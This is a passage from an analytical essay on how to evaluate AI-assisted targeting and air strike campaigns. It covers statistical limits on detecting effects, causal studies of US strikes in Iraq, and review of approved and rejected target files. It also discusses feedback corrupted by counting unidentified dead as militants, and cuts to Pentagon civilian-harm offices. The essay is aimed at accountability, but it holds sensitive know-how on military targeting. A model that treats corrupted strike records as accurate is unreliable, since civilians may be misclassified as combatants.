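The effect of a very effective campaign would therefore be detectable quickly. Mir and Moore's estimate for Pakistan, a fall of about half from 21 attacks a month, is large enough for this. Detecting a fall of 15% takes more than five years of records in total, and requires that nothing else change the level of violence during that time.

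Real attacks also cluster, because one attack may lead to another or belong to a wider offensive. *Modeling and Estimation for Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Models of Terrorist Activity* (2017) includes this clustering in its model of terrorism. If clustering makes the variance three times the average, every wait in the table triples, and detecting the fall to 17 takes about eight years on each side.

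A system that proposes 300 targets a day would propose about 290,000 in 32 months. More strikes would not shorten the 32-month wait, because the precision of the comparison depends on the number of attacks, and there would be one attack for every 450 proposed targets. In a campaign of 38 days, the length of the first American campaign against Iran in 2026, the comparison could reliably detect a fall from 20 attacks a month only if the rate dropped to about 7 or lower. If developers updated the ranking every month, the 32 months after the start would include 32 versions of the system, and the comparison could not show which of them worked.

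The result would also be an average over all the targets. If strikes on bomb-makers prevented six attacks a month and strikes on couriers provoked three, the analyst would see a net fall of three attacks and might recommend more of both kinds of strike.

Analysts could get faster results by counting something more common than attacks, such as militant checkpoints or threats to shopkeepers. But a group may remove its checkpoints to hide from drones while continuing to bomb, so a faster measure may also be a worse proxy.

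### What a different air campaign would have done in Iraq

American aircraft carried out 2,246 strikes in Iraq between February 2007 and July 2008. Over the same period, the US Army recorded 68,573 insurgent attacks, or about 137 a day. *Causal inference with spatio-temporal data* (Papadogeorgou, Imai and colleagues, 2022) used these records to estimate how many attacks would have followed if the strikes had been more frequent or in different places.

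Because strikes in one district can move attacks to another, Papadogeorgou and colleagues compared days instead of districts. They treated each day as a map of strikes across the whole country, followed by a map of attacks. They then looked for days that resembled a hypothetical strategy, such as an average of six strikes a day with the same geographical spread as in 2006, to estimate the effect of the strategy rather than of any single strike.

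They first modelled how likely each day's actual pattern of strikes was. The model accounts for attacks, strikes and simulated bombing runs over the previous day, week and month, as well as aid spending, population and the distance to cities, roads and rivers. They then weighted each day by the probability of its pattern under the imagined strategy divided by its probability under the model.

In a simplified example that ignores location, the model predicts an average of two strikes on a certain day, but four take place. Under a strategy that averages four a day, the probability of exactly four is about 20%, compared with 9% under the model, so the day gets a weight of about 2.2. A day with the same prediction but no strikes gets a weight of 0.14. The weighted average of later attacks is the estimate for the imagined strategy.

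The weight for a week-long strategy is the product of its seven daily weights. If each daily weight is 2.2, the product is more than 200, so one unusual week could dominate the result. Papadogeorgou and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to one, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The method needs no assumption about how far or how long the effects of a strike spread, but it does need many days of data and a correct model of where strikes fall. *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes* (2026) proposes an alternative that uses evidence from many separate places instead. But it states that its assumptions would be untenable in Iraq, because the effects of strikes there spread over kilometres.

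Extra strikes lasting one or three days made no substantial difference to the number of attacks. When they lasted a week or a month, attacks rose, especially around Baghdad and along the roads to the northern city of Mosul. After a single day of extra strikes, the estimates for Baghdad showed fewer attacks three days later but more after seven, so an officer who checked the results after three days would have missed the later rise and asked for more strikes.

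In another test, Papadogeorgou and colleagues kept the number of strikes at three a day but concentrated them on Baghdad. After a month, attacks fell in Baghdad and rose around Mosul, up to 400 km away. Analysts who counted attacks only in Baghdad would record a success, but they would see the shift if they had chosen a wide area in advance.

These estimates hold only if the model's probabilities are within a factor of 1.12 of the true ones, and that accuracy is hard to achieve in any model of where a country's air force will bomb. Papadogeorgou and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are fragile, attribute this partly to sparse data, and call for further analysis.

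Ground operations are the most obvious gap in the model. The vast majority of strikes supported American troops who were under attack. A planned ground offensive would increase both strikes and clashes the following week, but the model doesn't account for such plans. Only about 5% of the strikes were planned attacks on high-value targets, typically insurgent commanders, so the results are weak evidence about targeted killing.

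*Spatiotemporal Causal Inference with Arbitrary Spillover and Carryover Effects* (Mukaigawara, Imai and colleagues, 2025) extends the same group's earlier work. Raising the average from one strike a day to between two and six, for one to two weeks, led to an estimated 7.5 to 26 more small-arms attacks a day. The increases became statistically significant only after about nine days of heavier bombing. These results are not independent confirmation, because the data overlap with the earlier study's.

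Mukaigawara and colleagues also found that strikes on homes and other civilian buildings were no more likely to lead to attacks than strikes on military targets. Earlier research on Iraq had found more insurgent attacks after coalition forces killed civilians. Mukaigawara and colleagues conclude that insurgents wanted to prove they could still fight, and point out that about 70% of the extra small-arms attacks were within 10 km of major roads, where American patrols travelled. But insurgents carried out most of their attacks near roads anyway, so the location of the extra attacks is weak support for this conclusion. The test of civilian harm varied the harm only in Baghdad and followed attacks for only days, which is too short to rule out resentment that builds more slowly.

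A military could use this method on its own campaigns with better data than outside researchers have. It knows which ground operations it has planned, which aircraft were available and why each strike took place. If it recorded that information for every strike, the model of where strikes fall would be much more credible.

### Scores, cut-offs and missed shots

Analysts could test whether a score still works by sorting strikes by score and comparing the violence that followed in the same areas. If strikes on people with the highest scores reduce violence no more than strikes on people with middling scores, the extra points are no longer useful.

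A falling correlation between score and outcome doesn't prove harm, as Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case shows, so analysts also need to track the average outcome. They should look at the most recent strikes separately, because a good overall record can hide recent harm.

This comparison fails if the war changes in the meantime. For example, later strikes may look worse because a neighbouring state has started to arm the militants. If two districts have equally ranked targets and aircraft can cover only one of them this month, planners could reduce this problem by choosing at random, which would make the districts comparable. Militants who move between the two would still distort the result.

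Analysts can make a similar comparison without a lottery by using cases just above and just below a cut-off, as Dell and Querubin did with hamlet grades. Modern software could store every unrounded score automatically. Officers would have to keep the cut-off fixed, or at least record each change. If they lower it on days when they have too few targets, as one of Abraham's sources described in Gaza, the people just above it may differ from one day to the next.

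Later security can also be measured for a single hamlet, but there is no separate count of the violence that follows one person's death. The comparison therefore works better for places or whole groups than for individuals.

Comparing hits with misses, as Rigterink did, requires an honest record of failed strikes. A faster campaign would produce more hits and misses, but their effects would overlap. When aircraft strike hundreds of targets on the same day, nobody can attribute the next week's attacks to a single hit or miss.

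### Reviewing approved and rejected files

Many militaries could begin checking identities now. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 people as targets and analysts approve 900. Later investigation finds that 10% of the 1,000 were not fighters. If the share is 10% among both the approved and the rejected, the analysts' review did not reduce the error rate. If it is 5% among the approved and 55% among the rejected, the analysts removed more than half of the mistakes. Investigating only approved targets would not show whether their accuracy was due to the analysts or the software.

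Reviewers would need about 385 randomly chosen files to estimate a 10% error rate to within three percentage points. At an hour per file, this would take one person 48 working days, or a team of five about ten. To detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, they would need about 680 files from each period, or about two days' worth of targets at the pace of the war with Iran. Sampling can therefore reveal a decline in accuracy long before any count of attacks could show that the strikes had become less useful.

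The reviewers should not know the original decision, and they need evidence that was not in the file. In Airwars' fictional case, an intercepted text contains the words "launching soon", and an analyst who can't read the dialect relies on a machine translation because the duty translator is unavailable. A reviewer working from the same translation would probably approve the same strike, but might not with the help of a human translator.

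Identities are often hard to establish after a strike, particularly if the body and the phone are gone. Rejected targets are easier to follow because most of them are still alive. Some would later turn out to be important militants, and these cases are useful because a system can fail by overlooking people as well as by selecting the wrong ones.

### Corrupted feedback

All these checks depend on reports of what happened, which can be wrong in ways that favour whoever ordered the strikes.

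Suppose a strike kills ten men, of whom four are known militants, one is a known civilian and five are unidentified. The civilian share of the deaths is 10% if the military counts the five as militants and 60% if it counts them as civilians. It is 20% if the proportion of civilians among the five is the same as among the identified men. In 2012, The New York Times reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved otherwise. The administration denied this in 2016.

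The same rule would do more damage in a system that learns. Airwars warns that risk-scoring models often classify civilians as combatants. If the military records the unidentified dead as militants and trains the next version of a model on those records, many of the model's mistakes will count as successes, and its recorded accuracy could rise while its real accuracy falls.

US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific killed more than 120 people in 2025. According to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026), the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties found no civilians among them. The administration calls the dead narcoterrorists, but a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first strike may have been victims of human trafficking. If the Pentagon classifies everyone on a targeted boat as a combatant, its count of civilian deaths will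 be zero whoever is on board.

**Damage reports by the attacker.** Aircrews in the 1991 Gulf War reported destroying about eighty of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned afterwards, could not confirm any of them. The aircrews had probably hit decoys and lorries. Scud launches became less frequent, perhaps because the Iraqi crews had to hide, so the campaign may have partly worked even though its damage reports were wrong.

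Counts of civilian deaths have a similar weakness when the military investigates itself. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the official count for 2025, which excludes the boat strikes. The count comes from that spring's air campaign in Yemen, in which the Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counted at least 238 civilian deaths. The official count rests on only three incidents. One killed 68 people at a migrant detention centre, and missing it would have cut the total by 44%. Another 15 cases were still under review more than a year later, so the official count may rise.

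In May 2026, Admiral Cooper, the US commander, told senators that there was one active investigation into civilian casualties "from the 13,629 munitions" used against Iran. Airwars had recorded reports of civilian harm every day from the start of the war to the first ceasefire. The Intercept (2026) reported that Cooper also said the military had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The number of investigations depends on how many investigators there are, so cutting staff lowers this measure of harm without reducing civilian harm.

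Independent monitors make mistakes too. They may count a fighter as a civilian because his family describes him as one, and they receive fewer reports from remote places. A large gap between the two counts is a reason to investigate particular strikes, but it does not prove that either count is right.

If militants give up their phones to lower their targeting scores, the system may show fewer dangerous people, and the commanders using it may take that as progress. Analysts could detect this by keeping one source of information, such as interviews with defectors, out of the score and comparing it with the rankings. If defectors keep naming militant commanders who have low scores, the militants have probably adapted. The separate source has to stay secret, or they will adapt to it as well.

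Changes in militants' tactics can also distort the outcome measure. A group that switches from ten small attacks a month to one large bombing will appear to have weakened if analysts count only attacks. Counting deaths as well would reveal the switch.

A government may have good reasons to revise its aims, but it can also do so to escape a bad result. The American aims in Iran moved from missiles and nuclear weapons to shipping within five months. Evaluators can guard against this problem by continuing the old measures alongside the new ones and recording when and why the aim changed. The same precautions apply to scores. When Ukraine revises its point values, totals from before and after the change are no longer comparable, though hit counts still are.

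### Assessment doctrine and the US offices

US joint doctrine describes assessment as a continuous process in which staff monitor a campaign, evaluate its progress and recommend changes. It requires measures of both effectiveness and performance. The commander is responsible for the process, so the people who plan a campaign usually judge it too. After individual strikes, the doctrine calls for a report on the damage, whether the weapon worked and whether to strike again.

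Civilian harm has separate rules. In 2018, Congress ordered the Pentagon to put a senior civilian official in charge of policy on civilian casualties. The policy had to cover the causes of past incidents, contact with outside organizations and a public channel for allegations. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) notes that this work began during the first Trump administration. The Biden administration added a 133-action plan in 2022 and a research and training centre, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress then wrote into law.

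These offices collected information about who lived near a target and who had died. Any assessment of whether strikes were achieving their political aim would need this information, but the offices did not make one. In some cases their staff also acted as a red team, a group assigned to argue against a plan, and challenged proposed strikes.

In February 2025, the Pentagon's policy office and the Army separately proposed major changes to the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping a small office in Washington and closing the programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (2026) reports that nine chose the 65% cut and two asked to keep the full programme. Hegseth cut it much further anyway. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*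 reports that the Pentagon asked Congress for a repeal in May 2025, and that Representative Adam Smith later told the Army's leader that the department was breaking the law.

The DoD Inspector General (2026) examined the results in a report dated 13 May. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) described a further unreleased report.

| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
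|---|---|---|
| Staff across the department | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Central Command's team | 16 | 1 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Database of civilian harm | Due to open on 1 October 2025 | Funding ended |
| Steering committee | Seven meetings in two years | No meetings |

(Other reports put Central Command's original team at ten.)

Some problems predated the cuts. The DoD Inspector General found that the steering committee did not assign responsibility for the 133 actions until December 2024, more than two years into the plan, and that 15 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives, but it had fully achieved none when the plan ended that September. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon may not comply with its own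 policy, which federal law requires. The under secretary for policy did not agree that he needed a plan to ensure compliance.

Just Security notes that the administration dismissed the previous inspector general and that his successor's ties to the administration have raised doubts about the office's independence. If those doubts are justified, the office's critical findings are more believable. A former chief of harm assessments at the centre thought the report was too mild.

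According to Turse, the centre may not investigate major incidents such as the school strike in Minab. It has also developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. This could help with the backlog, but only if the assistant uses different information from the targeting system. If both rely on a database that lists a school as a barracks, the assistant will confirm the mistake.

In April 2026, the under secretary, Elbridge Colby, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders endorsed this, but by late August it was still a proposal. In September, a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters. The United States had co-founded the group but sent no delegation (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

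### Rules for pausing

Unlike early stopping in reinforcement learning, a rule for pausing strikes has to rely on the outcome, with all its random variation.

Suppose a command expects strikes to reduce attacks from 20 a month to 17. It agrees to pause the strikes if there are 60 or more attacks in three months, which would mean no reduction. A campaign that works exactly as planned would still trigger the pause about 12% of the time, while a useless campaign, with attacks still averaging 20 a month, would avoid it almost half the time. Lowering the limit to 55 would catch about three quarters of useless campaigns but interrupt 31% of successful ones. With the limit at 60, a successful campaign tested every quarter would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

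A pause may also come just before the strikes start to work. Al-Qaeda's letters suggest that the campaign in Pakistan did the most damage in 2010, after a long period in which the group replaced the people it lost. A strict rule could have ended the campaign in 2009.

A partial pause would be less risky than a full one. The command could stop striking the lowest-scoring targets while still striking people who are preparing an imminent attack. It added the lowest-scoring targets last, so strikes on them are the most likely to do more harm than good. If violence doesn't rise during the pause, the command has little reason to resume those strikes. However, fear of drones would persist for a while, so a short pause could make the strikes look less useful than they were.

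Leaders can ignore any rule they set for themselves. A rule is more likely to hold if someone outside the command announces that the campaign has reached the limit, and if continuing requires a written reason.

### The objection that commanders cannot wait

If strikes prevent three attacks a month, a commander who waits 32 months for proof will fail to prevent 96 attacks. Troops under fire can't wait even an hour, and a war may end before anyone has enough data. Commanders have always had to act on incomplete evidence, and a rule against doing so would help the enemy.

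If strikes instead provoke three attacks a month, continuing them for 32 months without checking their effect causes 96 attacks. Research on similar campaigns can indicate which mistake is more likely, and the evidence from Pakistan, Iraq and South Vietnam doesn't justify assuming that strikes help unless proven otherwise.

Officials can usually collect evidence without pausing a campaign, by storing scores, logging misses and sampling files. Urgent strikes can go ahead and be reviewed afterwards, and many targets aren't urgent. US drones struck in Pakistan for fourteen years, long enough to detect even fairly small changes if officials had settled on fixed measures at the start.

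Some of the checking also makes strikes more effective. Central Command told Hegseth's staff that its civilian harm team had improved the command's precision and accuracy, "making us more lethal", and that cutting the team would raise the risk of hitting the wrong targets. Central Command had an interest in defending its staff, but its officers were contradicting a defense secretary who had made his preference clear. The whole programme cost about $80 million a year.

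The objection is strongest for short wars with modest effects, where no method will give a reliable answer in time and commanders have to rely on judgement and evidence from earlier campaigns. The objection is much weaker for a second round of strikes. When the United States resumed bombing Iran in July 2026, its planners already knew that the spring campaign had not ended the war.
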